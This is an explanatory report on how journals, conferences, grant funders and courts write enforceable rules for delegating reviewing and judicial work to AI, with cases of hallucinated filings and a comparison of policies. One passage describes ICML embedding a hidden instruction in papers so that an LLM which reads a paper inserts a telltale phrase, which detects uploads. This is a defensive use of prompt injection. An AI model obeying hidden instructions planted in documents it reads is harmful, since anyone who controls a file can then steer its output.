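# How institutions write enforceable rules for AI delegation in trusted judgment roles

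## What is being delegated, and what makes a rule enforceable

Journals, conferences, grant agencies, courts and licensing bodies depend on people whose judgment they trust. A peer reviewer advises an editor on whether a paper is sound, a panellist ranks proposals for a funder, a judge decides cases, and an engineer or doctor signs off on a design or diagnosis. All of them do evaluative work, which means judging the merit, truth or legality of something on an institution's behalf. Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can now produce a plausible version of much of this work in seconds. Delegation means letting an LLM form all or part of a judgment that the institution has entrusted to a person. Many institutions have written rules on how much delegation they will accept, but with many of those rules, nobody can tell who has broken them.

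Many peer reviewers and judges already use AI tools. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed reviewers for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest conferences in its field. About half of those who answered (662 of 1,311) had used an LLM at some point in the process. The Queens Daily Eagle (2026), in *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors*, cites a Northwestern University survey of US federal judges. More than 60 percent of the judges who answered had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and around 22 percent used one weekly or daily.

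### Four cases

In the anonymous survey, one ICML reviewer admitted that they had perhaps sometimes been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". This is the least visible form of delegation, because the reviewer may have read the paper and typed every word of the review, and an editor would find nothing odd in it.

The grant panellists in the second case left slightly more evidence of their AI use. A Polish company that was refused funding from the EIC Accelerator, an EU programme, complained that the experts had used outside AI systems to prepare their reviews. It feared that this had made the evaluation unfair and leaked its business secrets. EISMEA, the agency in charge, investigated and established that some of the experts had used AI to edit their reviews and research background information. The European Ombudsman's letter *How the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive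 Agency (EISMEA)…* (2026) turned down the complaint about the evaluation itself but opened an inquiry into the rules for experts.

On July 20, 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued an order in a civil rights case that named the wrong parties and described allegations absent from the complaint. Wingate told the US Senate Judiciary Committee in a letter that a law clerk had used Perplexity, a generative AI tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant", and that an early draft had gone onto the public docket without the usual rounds of review. Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, gave a similar explanation involving an intern and ChatGPT. Both judges withdrew their opinions after litigants pointed out the errors, as ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* recounts.

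The licensed professional is Stephen Aarons, a defence lawyer in New Mexico who took over a client's appeal against a murder conviction and had ChatGPT summarise the trial. The brief Aarons filed contained invented police testimony from witnesses who did not exist. In September 2026 the state's Supreme Court held Aarons in contempt, fined him $5,000 and said it would refer the matter to the disciplinary board, according to the Reuters report *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (Scarcella, 2026).

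The lawyer's and the judge's delegation came to light because a court filing has an opponent who reads it closely and a record to compare it with. The reviewer may have delegated at least as much, but a peer review has no such opponent or record.

### Why institutions ask for a person

A rule that bars LLMs from reviewing papers because they review badly needs a new justification with every model release. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes an experiment in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 manuscripts from a 2017 conference that had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Four of the models accepted nearly everything, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two thirds. Those models are now old, and even then the evidence was mixed. The AI conference AAAI gave each of 22,977 papers one review from a system built on GPT-5, alongside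 at least two human reviews. Verma reports that the authors and committee members AAAI surveyed found the AI reviews useful and preferred them to the human ones, especially on technical accuracy. A rule meant to outlast these models therefore has to address what a conference would lose if an LLM's review were as good as an expert's.

One better reason is independence, which matters however good the text is. An editor consults three reviewers because they will probably make different mistakes. If all three rely on the same model, the editor gets something closer to one opinion than three, and using different models may not help much. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had models from three companies revise 86 student essays. All the models pushed the essays in the same direction, while the students' own revisions were smaller and went in many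 directions.

Expertise is another. A funder chooses a panellist for what that person knows, and needs them to apply that knowledge to the proposal. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research, treats understanding the whole proposal as a core task of the reviewer in *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026). The objection to handing over the work applies to people as well as machines. Briefing slides for EU evaluators, *Horizon Europe Proposal Evaluation*, tell experts to evaluate the proposals themselves and not to pass the work to another person.

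Confidentiality is a reason to limit what reviewers enter into an AI system. Authors and applicants share unpublished ideas with reviewers, and a reviewer who pastes those ideas into an online chatbot discloses them to the company that runs it. This reason is narrower than the others because it mostly doesn't apply when the model runs on the reviewer's own computer.

Last, someone has to answer for the decision. After the two judges explained themselves, Senator Charles Grassley argued in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use* that it "ultimately doesn't matter" which clerk or intern made the errors. A lawyer cannot blame a paralegal for a bad brief, and judges sign their orders. In a British funding call, AI removed half of the applications from cybersecurity researchers before any human had seen them, according to Times Higher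 Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Applicants objected strongly to non-human review itself. Ten days later, Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE, the organisation behind the call, had agreed to look again at every application.

### Three kinds of help

An LLM can help a person understand the material, form the assessment, or word it. Most people intuitively separate these uses, and so did the permissive one of ICML's two policies for its 2026 reviewers. It allowed reviewers to use LLMs to understand a paper and polish a review, but banned "delegation of judgement and critique". In the organisers' model workflow, the reviewer reads the paper and asks the LLM clarifying questions. The reviewer then writes down the strengths, the weaknesses, a verdict and three reasons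 for it without the LLM, and uses it again only to polish the prose.

But the three kinds of help overlap. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that starts from a review written before ChatGPT existed. The reviewer liked the paper's results, asked how the authors had batched their training data, suggested an application, and admitted to not being an expert in the area. The researchers then had an LLM polish the review. The polished version added a decision to reject, a complaint that the experiments did not show a significant advance, a request for more detailed ablation studies (tests that remove one component at a time), and a remark that one design choice seemed arbitrary. The human reviewer had made none of these points, so a reviewer who submitted this version would have received an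 assessment after asking for help with wording.

The prompt in that example did not tell the model to preserve the content. Saha and colleagues advise reviewers to include that instruction and to check the result. The instruction helps, but it does not guarantee that the meaning is preserved, and a reviewer who does not reread the text will not notice a change. In part of their experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked only for grammar corrections, and the models still changed the meaning. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready for them. A Claude Haiku model's "grammar" edit reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and dropped the "perhaps". These were small, cheap models, and larger ones may make fewer such changes.

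Help with understanding can also shape the judgment itself. Aarons wanted a summary of the trial, and the summary's fabrications became the client's argument. Even an accurate summary involves choices about what matters, which is presumably why ICML banned summaries while allowing clarifying questions. But a reviewer who asks enough clarifying questions ends up with the equivalent of a summary. Checking a proof is also hard to classify, because it is understanding if the reviewer is lost and assessment if the reviewer is looking for errors. ICML's permissive policy did not mention checking technical correctness, and 40.7 percent of the surveyed reviewers under that policy reported using an LLM for it.

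So the three kinds of help describe well what institutions care about, but a boundary between them is hard for an outsider to check, since the finished review may look the same on either side.

### The parts of an enforceable rule

An enforceable rule needs six things: a defined act, a person who has accepted the rule, evidence left by a breach, someone who looks for that evidence, a fair way to decide what it proves, and a penalty. A rule is verifiable if a third party can check the evidence. ICML's organisers had all six when they rejected 497 papers in March 2026 because reviewers who had agreed not to use an LLM submitted reviews showing that they had (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). Rules rarely have all six, and each part's role is easier to see when that part is missing.

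Under a bill that State Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced in New York in November 2026, a judge commits misconduct by issuing an order that contains "fabricated legal authority", meaning statutes or cases that do not exist. This rule defines an act, which an instruction to "exercise your own judgment" does not.

Whether someone accepted a rule can decide a case. FedScoop reports that Judge Neals had only a verbal policy on AI and put it in writing after the intern's draft had reached the docket. Written notice can also fail. ICML displayed each reviewer's assigned policy on the reviewing site, but two months after the reviews, 124 of 1,281 surveyed reviewers said they were unsure which policy had applied to them. Some may have forgotten, and Kim and colleagues suspect that others did not want to say.

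The ERC clearly bans AI summaries, even from models that run privately on a reviewer's own machine, but a breach there would probably leave no evidence. In Australia in 2023, a grant applicant found the words "regenerate response", a button label from ChatGPT, at the bottom of an assessor's report. The applicant's research office complained, and the report disappeared from the assessment, according to Research Professional News' *Use of generative artificial intelligence by grant assessors could “compromise integrity”*. The applicant had found evidence of AI use, but the Australian Research Council did not ban assessors from using AI until afterwards.

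In a letter to EISMEA, the European Ombudsman asked whether the agency examines experts' use of AI on its own initiative or only after a complaint. The Ombudsman also asked what rules exist, whether contracts could mention AI, and whether experts must disclose their use of it. Anyone assessing a rule could ask the same questions.

The remaining two parts belong together because how fair a procedure must be depends on what the accused could lose. Under Hinchey's bill, the State Commission on Judicial Conduct would choose a sanction only after determining how culpable the judge was and whether the fabrication had affected the outcome.

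### Input, process, output and signer

A rule about AI can attach to any of four things, and the choice largely settles what evidence there will be.

An input rule, such as "Do not paste the proposal into ChatGPT," governs what a person uploads. Evidence of a violation is in the AI company's records or, if the institution supplies the tool, in the institution's logs. Reviewers who use private accounts leave nothing that a conference can inspect, unless the document contains something that will appear in the model's answer.

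A rule on the process governs how the person reached the judgment. The ERC forbids reviewers to let an AI system write a first draft, even one they later revise, because drafting already involves evaluation. Process rules come closest to what institutions care about, but the process leaves the least evidence. Notes, saved drafts and editing histories are evidence only if people are required to keep them. Under procedures Wingate has since adopted, every draft gets a second independent review, and staff must print each cited case and attach it to the final version, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. The printouts prove that somebody retrieved the cases, but not that anyone thought about them.

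Hinchey's bill applies to the output, so judges remain free to use AI. Anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a cited case exists. But an order drafted entirely by an LLM complies if its citations are real.

A rule on the signer makes a named person responsible for the work, however it was produced. The New Mexico court faulted Aarons for failing to verify the filing, a duty Aarons would also have had if a careless assistant had written it. The evidence needed to enforce such a rule is a signature and a defect in the work. Many respondents to the ICML survey wanted peer review to work this way, with reviewers accountable for what they sign and no policing of the tools they use.

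That proposal is attractive, but it doesn't transfer well from courts to peer review. Anyone can recognise a false citation, but it is much harder to hold someone responsible for a shallow judgment that a paper lacks significance, and many reviewers make such judgments without an LLM. Survey respondents also disagreed about what it means to own a review. Some thought the analysis had to come from the reviewer, while others thought it was enough that the reviewer could defend every claim. The first view calls for a process rule and the second for a signer rule. A reviewer who adopts an LLM's criticisms after checking them carefully breaks the process rule but follows the signer rule.

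### Two ways a test can be wrong

Anyone looking for breaches needs a test, and that test can be wrong in two ways. It can flag someone who kept the rule (a false positive) or clear someone who broke it (a missed case). The false positive rate is the share of rule-abiding cases that the test flags. People easily confuse it with the share of flagged cases that are innocent, but the two can differ greatly.

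Suppose a conference has 1,000 reviews, of which 100 break the rule, and its test catches 80 of those. With a false positive rate of 1 percent, the test also flags 9 of the 900 honest reviews. About one in ten of the 89 accusations is therefore wrong. If only 10 reviews broke the rule, the same test would catch 8 and flag about 10 of the 990 honest ones, so more than half of the accusations would be wrong.

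This problem gets worse as the number of reviews grows. Saha and colleagues use the example of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference that had over 75,000 reviews in 2025. If all of those reviews had followed the rule, a false positive rate of 0.1 percent would have produced 75 wrongful accusations of misconduct, and a rate of 3 percent would have produced 2,250.

Looking up a citation carries little risk of a false accusation, since the case either exists or does not. The risk is much greater when an institution guesses from the wording of a review whether an LLM wrote it. The institution can require stronger evidence before it flags anyone, which protects more honest people but misses more offenders. How much evidence it should require depends on the penalty, because a test that justifies asking a reviewer a polite question may be far too loose to justify rejecting that reviewer's paper.

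## Drawing the line between allowed and forbidden help: journals and conferences

An institution has to define a breach before anyone can look for one, and conferences disagree even about whether reviewers may use an LLM to correct their English. Between February 2025 and January 2026, a machine learning researcher could have reviewed for four large conferences under three different rules. ICML and the computer vision conference CVPR forbade it, NeurIPS allowed it, and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) allowed it if the reviewer disclosed it.

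Kim and colleagues compared policies from 2025 and 2026 and found that every venue wanted reviewers to judge independently, take responsibility for what they wrote, and keep papers out of tools that might leak them. The venues disagree about which uses of AI are compatible with those aims.

### What current rules allow

Kim and colleagues sort the rules into four groups, running from no LLM use at all to broad use with disclosure.

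Prohibition rules forbid some or all use of AI. ICML's 2025 rule barred reviewers from writing reviews with generative AI and from entering any part of a submission or review into it. CVPR 2026 gives two reasons for its ban: reviewers' comments must "faithfully represent their original opinions", and online chatbots collect conversations to improve their models. Only the first reason applies to a model running on the reviewer's own computer. CVPR also forbids translating and paraphrasing with an LLM, which presumably burdens reviewers who write in a second language most.

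ISCA, a computer architecture conference, adds a better argument about confidentiality in its *Guidelines for Use of Generative AI Tools*. Even a draft review reveals what is in an unpublished paper, so a reviewer who pastes only their own words into an insecure chatbot has still disclosed some of the paper's contents.

That argument is a problem for polishing-only rules, which let an LLM improve the wording of a person's own assessment but not supply its content. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), whose conferences include CHI, allows this kind of help but forbids reviewers from sharing paper content with LLMs. *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, from the ACM conference RESPECT, also bans uploading papers to plagiarism detectors and summarisers. The 2027 *Reviewer Guidelines* for AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems, allow proofreading help but ban entering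 any text, figures, results or code from a submission into an LLM. The journals *Nature* and *PNAS* also limit reviewers to help with language, though *Nature* lets them share manuscript content with tools that are not "unsecured or public".

The publisher Elsevier updated its rules in 2026. *Using AI in peer review with confidence* (Panda, 2026) explains that reviewers may use an LLM to improve the language and structure of a report they have written, and to search the general background literature. They must use a private tool, one that does not retain, reuse, share or learn from what they enter. Even then, they may not paste in any of the manuscript, and any report they polish with the tool must contain no confidential content from the manuscript. That last condition seems hard to meet if the report is specific.

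NeurIPS 2025 also let reviewers ask an LLM about an unfamiliar concept, much as they might consult Wikipedia, provided they did not share the submission or its code. ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for computational linguistics conferences, lets reviewers use tools that help check proofs.

Disclosure rules allow AI use if the person reports it. ICLR 2026 and COLM 2026, a conference on language modelling, required reviewers to disclose all LLM use, "whether cosmetic or not". ICLR did not directly forbid reviews written from scratch by an LLM, but it warned that reviewers would be responsible for any falsehoods and that giving a confidential paper to an LLM could violate the conference's code of ethics. Under QIP's *Policy for AI in Reviewing*, for a 2027 quantum information conference, reviewers similarly record the nature and extent of their AI use in a field of the review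 form, and must independently verify any AI analysis they rely on.

*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (Lu, Luo and Yu, 2026) shows that journals within a single discipline can be just as divided, with examples from finance and accounting. In finance, the *Journal of Finance* lets referees draft reports with AI if they check the facts and remain accountable, while the *Journal of Financial Economics* follows Elsevier's much narrower rule. In accounting, *The Accounting Review* allows AI help with language, and *Contemporary Accounting Research* allows no AI help.

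| Venue | Help allowed | May the manuscript go into an LLM? | Must the reviewer disclose use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2025 | None | No | Not applicable |
| CVPR 2026 | None | No | Not applicable |
| *Contemporary Accounting Research* | None | No | Not applicable |
| ACM conferences | Grammar, spelling, clarity | No | No |
| *The Accounting Review* | Language | No | Yes |
| Elsevier journals | Language, structure, general literature search | No | Yes, except for basic spelling, grammar and punctuation checks |
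| NeurIPS 2025 | Concepts, grammar, phrasing | No | No |
| ICML 2026, permissive policy | Understanding, related work, polishing | Yes, if the tool meets privacy conditions | No |
| ICLR 2026 | Broad | Only if the paper stays confidential | Yes |

Organisers revise these rules almost every year. For 2026, NeurIPS withdrew its general permission and allowed only an LLM supplied by the conference, on specified papers. ICLR kept its disclosure duty for 2027 but made it stricter. Its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires reviewers who use an LLM to write or edit any part of a review to also submit the original assessment they wrote themselves and their exchanges with the LLM. AAAI's 2027 call for papers regulates authors' use of AI and describes an official AI review, but has no rule on human reviewers' use of their own tools.

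### How ICML let people choose

ICML moved from a complete ban in 2025 to a choice between two policies in 2026. The conservative policy prohibited LLM use at every stage, with an exception for "inadvertent" use in tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. The permissive policy came with a list of acts:

| Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|
| Entering the submission into a privacy-compliant LLM | Entering it into any other LLM |
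| Asking clarifying questions about the submission | Asking for a summary |
| Asking about background concepts, or concepts introduced earlier in the paper | Asking for an assessment of quality or significance, or for strengths and weaknesses |
| Asking for related work and its connections or overlaps with the paper | Asking for key points, an outline, or questions for the authors |
| Polishing the final review | Having the LLM write the review |

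"Privacy-compliant" meant that the provider did not train on logged data and limited how long it kept it. An ordinary paid subscription qualified if the reviewer had opted out of training. ICML admitted this definition was an oversimplification.

*Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes the two surveys of past reviewers on which the organisers based the policy. The first offered a choice between limited and broader LLM use, and several respondents asked why a full ban was not an option, so the organisers added one to the second. About 70 percent of respondents said they would likely use an LLM to polish their reviews, and about 40 percent said that losing writing help would hamper them and might make them stop reviewing. Summarising was the next most popular use after those that ICML allowed, but the organisers excluded it because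 they wanted people to do the assessing.

For each paper, authors could require the conservative policy or allow the permissive one. Reviewers could prefer either policy or say that both were acceptable. A paper whose authors required the conservative policy went only to reviewers working under that policy, while other papers could have reviewers of both kinds. Authors could therefore veto the permissive policy, and *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes LLM use as allowed "as long as authors consent". Each reviewer followed one policy for all their papers. ICML did not tell authors which policy their reviewers followed, or tell reviewers what a paper's authors had chosen.

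The organisers also needed enough reviewers willing to work without an LLM, so they required any reviewer who was an author on a conservative-policy paper to accept that policy for their own reviewing.

Of the 23,918 main-track papers, 29.4 percent had authors who required the conservative policy. Among the 16,824 reviewers whom ICML asked in advance, 16.2 percent preferred the conservative policy, 33.9 percent preferred the permissive one, and 49.9 percent accepted either. The second survey had suggested much more demand for a ban, with about half of respondents saying they would require the conservative policy as authors and about 40 percent strongly preferring it as reviewers. But only 74 of the 500 people contacted had replied, and those with strong views were probably more likely to do so. An organisation that polls its members before writing a rule could easily misjudge their views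 in the same way.

Few reviewers preferred the conservative policy, but reviewers wrote roughly 53,000 reviews under it, compared with 34,000 under the permissive policy. Every paper that required the conservative policy needed all of its reviewers to follow it, and many of them came from the large group that accepted either policy.

### Why prior consent helps

Agarwal and colleagues expected the conservative policy's enforcement to be less adversarial than that of earlier bans because reviewers were largely opting in. When ICML later rejected papers, Agarwal and colleagues stressed that the 398 reviewers responsible had broken rules they had "previously explicitly agreed to".

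ICML let reviewers ask for the permissive policy, which weakens the excuses they could reasonably have offered under a uniform ban. Someone who struggles to write in English, for example, might have said that a ban on polishing treated them unfairly, or that they would never have agreed to review on those terms. ICML had reserved the right to override a reviewer's request, but in Kim and colleagues' breakdown of choices and assignments, nobody who preferred the permissive policy was assigned the conservative one. The penalties are therefore much easier to defend than if ICML had forced reluctant reviewers to work without an LLM.

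Consent also gives authors stronger grounds for complaint. Authors who required the conservative policy received a specific promise about how reviewers would treat their paper. A reviewer who uploaded it to an LLM broke that promise, even if the review was excellent.

The choice was not completely free. Authors had to nominate one of themselves as a reviewer for each submission, so many people reviewed because they wanted to submit a paper. An author who insisted on the conservative policy could bind a co-author who preferred the permissive one. Area chairs, who oversee each paper's review, also invited 486 reviewers during the reviewing period, and ICML required them to follow the conservative policy or decline. These people were still told the rule, but they had less choice than the word "consent" suggests. Consent also doesn't show that a particular reviewer used an LLM, so it only helps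 once there is good evidence of a breach.

### May a reviewer ask an LLM to check a proof?

Suppose a reviewer has worked through a paper's main theorem but cannot tell whether the third step of the proof holds, and wants to ask an LLM.

Under the complete bans at CVPR 2026 and ICML 2025, reviewers would break the rule by asking an AI even about a textbook lemma, if they asked in order to write the review. The rule is easy to understand, but a wrong proof may get through review as a result.

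A rule that allows AI only for polishing also forbids using it to check a proof, because that is not help with wording. At most of these venues, pasting in the proof would also break the upload ban. An Elsevier reviewer could search the literature for similar arguments, as long as the search did not reveal unpublished details.

Venues that allow help with concepts differ on whether a reviewer may use AI to check a doubtful step in a proof. ACL Rolling Review permits it. Under the NeurIPS 2025 rule, the reviewer could ask whether a known inequality holds under certain conditions but could not paste in the proof. That works when the step is standard, but if the step is the paper's new idea, even a carefully generalised question may reveal it.

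ICML's permissive policy is harder to apply. A reviewer may upload the paper and ask an LLM why the third step of an argument follows, but probably not whether the step is wrong. A good answer to the permitted question may still be that the step doesn't follow, with an explanation. The reviewer then has a criticism they didn't ask for, and the policy doesn't cover what they should do with it. Ignoring a real error would be absurd, so the sensible reading, which ICML could have stated explicitly, is that the reviewer may use the criticism after confirming it independently.

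Under ICLR's 2026 rule, the reviewer could ask the LLM as long as they kept the paper confidential and disclosed the use, and they would be responsible if the LLM's objection turned out to be false. The 2027 rule requires reviewers to submit a self-written assessment with the final review, and treats "substantial mismatches" between the two as misrepresentation. If the LLM finds a fatal error, and the reviewer confirms it and changes their recommendation, the two documents will differ substantially. The reviewer has then broken the rule despite reporting everything. The organisers probably don't want to punish such a person, and a field for explaining what changed and why would solve the problem.

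Expanding bullet points into prose may be worse, even though it looks safer. A reviewer who writes "baselines weak" and asks for a paragraph could get back a list of missing comparisons they never considered. ICML's model workflow lets the reviewer write the summary as bullets, but the policy does not settle whether turning notes into paragraphs counts as polishing or writing. Kim and colleagues listed the two as separate uses in their survey. Elsevier's permission covers a report the reviewer has already written, and a few bullets probably don't count as one. The *Journal of Finance*, however, allows drafting. ICLR's 2027 rule works well here because the senior area chairs can compare the bullets with the final review and see which points were added.

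Lu and colleagues conclude that a model can do the technical check of a paper while people judge its contribution. They had GPT-4o referee papers from 2024 finance meetings and score them for originality, significance, correctness and exposition. They then checked which papers the top three finance journals published within two years. A paper whose overall score was one standard deviation higher was 44 percent more likely to be published, after controlling for its authors' reputation. The scores for correctness and exposition predicted publication, but those for originality and significance did not. The newer GPT-5 produced the same pattern.

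The experiment is weak support for a permanent boundary. Only 6.5 percent of the papers reached a top journal, or about 18 in the main sample of 276, so the experiment could easily have missed a real but modest signal in the significance scores. Publication is also an imperfect measure of whether a paper is correct or important, and both models are now old. A better reason to treat proof checking differently is that the reviewer, the editor and the authors can all examine a step that an LLM flags as faulty, but have much less to check when it calls a paper insignificant.

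### Clauses that leave evidence

Many of the most important clauses in these rules describe a reviewer's state of mind. CVPR wants comments that represent the reviewer's original opinions, QIP wants reviewers to exercise their own judgment, and Elsevier wants the scientific assessment to remain the reviewer's own. A reviewer who copied an LLM's verdict can always say they read the paper and agreed. ICML's exception for inadvertent use has a similar problem because it depends on what the reviewer knew about the software.

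ICML's permissive policy defines "delegation of judgement" through specific acts, such as asking for an outline. This helps reviewers who want to comply, but it does much less for enforcement, because permitted and forbidden questions are recorded in the same private chat history. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledged that parts of the policy, including the privacy condition, were "not realistically enforceable", and said they would trust reviewers, as conferences always had with confidential papers. They also knew that allowing polishing would rule out some detection tools, since an honest reviewer's text might then look machine-written.

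An upload ban is more promising, because the organisers control the file that the reviewer receives. They can add a hidden instruction for an LLM to include a random phrase in its output. If the phrase appears in the review, the organisers can tell that the file was uploaded. ICML used this method to enforce its conservative policy.

Clauses about the finished review are easier still to check. Under both of ICML's policies, a reviewer could face discipline for hallucinated content, such as a reference that does not exist. CVPR's definition of a "highly irresponsible" review includes generic comments that could apply to any paper and factual errors that show superficial reading. An area chair can look for these without knowing whether the reviewer used an LLM. The definition also covers reviews that an LLM generated or "substantially assisted". This part is narrower than CVPR's ban on any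 use. A reviewer who only had an LLM correct punctuation has broken the ban but has probably not written a highly irresponsible review. Reviewers may have trouble telling how much help counts as "substantially assisted".

When complaints about LLM-written reviews grew during its 2026 cycle, ICLR based its enforcement on defects in the finished text. It already required disclosure of LLM use, but the penalties it announced for reviewers applied to very poor reviews containing false claims, misrepresentations or invented references. Authors who received such reviews were to send the evidence confidentially to the area chairs. This procedure was unlikely to penalize a careful reviewer who used an LLM and concealed it.

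The mismatch clause in ICLR's 2027 rule comes closer to checking who formed the judgment, because the conference has both the reviewer's original assessment and the final review. The check still depends on the reviewer having written the original. ICLR forbids reviewers from using AI to write it, but a reviewer who does so and submits two matching documents breaks the rule without creating a mismatch.

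A reviewer rule should still include a sentence about independent judgment, because honest reviewers need it for cases the list of acts leaves out, such as the proof check. The rule should tie penalties to things a third party can examine: an invented reference, a planted phrase, or an unexplained difference between two texts on file.

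## Protecting confidential material: grant agencies

Conferences mostly argue about how much help a reviewer may have, but the large public funders started with who else gets to see the application. An applicant describes research that nobody has done yet, so a leak can let someone else take the idea. Funders already had reviewers sign confidentiality agreements, and in 2023 the main US science funders extended those agreements to cover AI tools.

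### What NIH reviewers promise

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of biomedical research, banned its reviewers from using generative AI in June 2023. *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (NIH, 2023), notice NOT-OD-23-149, bars reviewers from using an LLM or similar tool to analyse an application or formulate a critique of it. It also bars them from sharing the critique, or the application's content or "original concepts", with an online AI tool. A reviewer therefore breaks the rule by describing the applicant's idea to ChatGPT, even in their own words, or by asking an online chatbot to fix the grammar of their review.

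NIH argues that an AI tool needs substantial detail about an application to produce a critique, and that nobody can guarantee where that detail will end up.

Before a review meeting, each reviewer signs a Security, Confidentiality and Nondisclosure Agreement. NIH revised this form so that reviewers certify that they understand and will comply with the ban on uploading. Members of NIH's advisory councils sign a similar agreement. Someone who needs AI for accessibility can get an exception, but must tell the official in charge of the meeting before using it.

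NIH referred reviewers to its existing December 2021 rules on breaches of review confidentiality instead of creating new penalties, so it can handle an upload like any other leak. Basing the rule on confidentiality helps the agency because it has to prove only that a disclosure took place, and the reviewer has already agreed in writing that disclosure is wrong.

Violations are hard to prove. The notice describes no method, such as the hidden instructions ICML used, for detecting uploads from private accounts. The ban is still in force, and NIH (2026) repeated it in a set of reminders in May.

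### The Australian case

On July 7, 2023, two weeks after a similar ban by the NIH, the Australian Research Council (ARC) banned assessors from using generative AI. *Generative AI banned from research grant assessments* (How) notes that the ban came days after reports that assessors had used ChatGPT. The Twitter account ARC Tracker had aired the allegations in late June, including one that an assessor's report ended with the stray words "regenerate response".

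Several other researchers told Research Professional News that they believed AI had partly written their assessments. When the outlet asked the ARC whether it had discovered any AI use, a spokesperson declined to disclose "confidential information". There is therefore good public evidence that one report contained chatbot text, but no way to tell how many others did.

The ARC justified its ban mainly on confidentiality grounds, but the stray button label showed only that the assessor had copied text out of ChatGPT. What the assessor had typed in had to be inferred. The researcher behind ARC Tracker thought the ban missed the underlying problem and wanted applicants to be able to flag any unprofessional report. These would include "zombie reviews", written by AI or not, that merely restate the application. An advantage of this proposal is that applicants already have all the evidence.

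### How the current rules differ

The ARC has since relaxed its ban. Under a policy that took effect on April 28 (ARC, 2026), assessors may use AI to help with the grammar, spelling, formatting and readability of an assessment they have drafted. They should not use it to help form an opinion of the application, and entering any application material into a public AI tool is a "serious breach of confidentiality". The ARC also says it will ask assessors about their AI use. If it suspects misuse, it removes the assessment from the process without waiting for an investigation. This does little harm to an innocent assessor, but the applicant could lose a favourable report.

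UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, has a similar rule. UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* lets assessors use AI to refine the language of a review, as long as they don't enter any part of the application or ask the AI to understand, summarise or evaluate it. Assessors also must not speculate about whether the applicant used AI. Without this rule, some would probably mark down applications that read as if a chatbot had written them.

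The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has the narrowest rule of the five funders compared here. Its *Notice to Research Community* (2023) prohibits reviewers from uploading proposals or review information to "non-approved" AI tools, and treats anything entered into a tool outside NSF's firewall as public. Reviewers may give a chatbot information that is already public. They sign a confidentiality pledge, Form 1230P, and serve as special government employees, so they are bound by the same disclosure laws as NSF staff.

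NSF later added AI to its definition of research misconduct. The wording quoted in Old Dominion University's *NSF has Updated it Research Misconduct guidelines on using AI* applies to awards from December 8, 2025 and covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism committed with AI tools, including in the review of proposals. It does not list delegation itself as misconduct. The guide that contains the definition may soon change. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) reports that NSF proposed a complete overhaul of the guide in July 2026.

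The ERC is the only one of the five to set out confidentiality and non-delegation as two separate principles.

| Funder | May AI polish the review? | Where may the reviewer enter the application? | Is there a ban on delegating the assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Not with online tools | Not in online tools | Yes, but justified by confidentiality |
| NSF | Not with unapproved tools | Only in approved tools | No |
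| UKRI | Yes | Nowhere | Yes |
| ARC | Yes | Not in public tools | Yes |
| ERC | Yes | Only in secure systems | Yes, as a separate principle |

### What remains when the model is secure

In a 2023 blog post, reposted by the University of New England as *Using AI in Peer Review Is a Breach of Confidentiality*, NIH's review centre explained the ban on using AI to assist in peer review. It argued that using AI would breach reviewers' duty to keep applications confidential. That conclusion doesn't hold for an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, because a reviewer can run it on their own computer without sending the application to anyone else.

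NIH's wording still seems to forbid reviewers from using an offline model to analyse an application, because its ban on AI analysis makes no exception for such models. But a reviewer who breaks the rule this way can fairly say that they have caused none of the harm NIH described.

In a 2023 notice, NSF judged that no AI tool available at the time met its confidentiality standards. If the agency approves one, nothing in the notice would stop a reviewer from asking that tool to write the whole review.

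The ERC lets reviewers upload a proposal to an AI system run by their university if contracts rule out storage by the provider, use for training, and access by unauthorised people. Reviewers still may not ask that system to assess the proposal's methods or novelty, or even to check whether a finished review has missed anything important. ICML left unsettled whether a secure local tool may expand a reviewer's bullet points into paragraphs. The ERC allows this as long as the tool adds no judgments, though it says it would prefer the bullet points.

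Some funders are now trying AI in assessment themselves, which makes the question more pressing. According to Granted AI's *ARPA-H Will Let LLMs Read Your IGoR Proposal*, a blog post from a company that serves grant applicants, the US health research agency ARPA-H plans to use secure LLMs to help with the initial review of proposals for one programme. From October 2026, UKRI is exploring AI-assisted assessment, starting with a retrospective trial that compares an AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made, so no applicant can lose a grant because of it.

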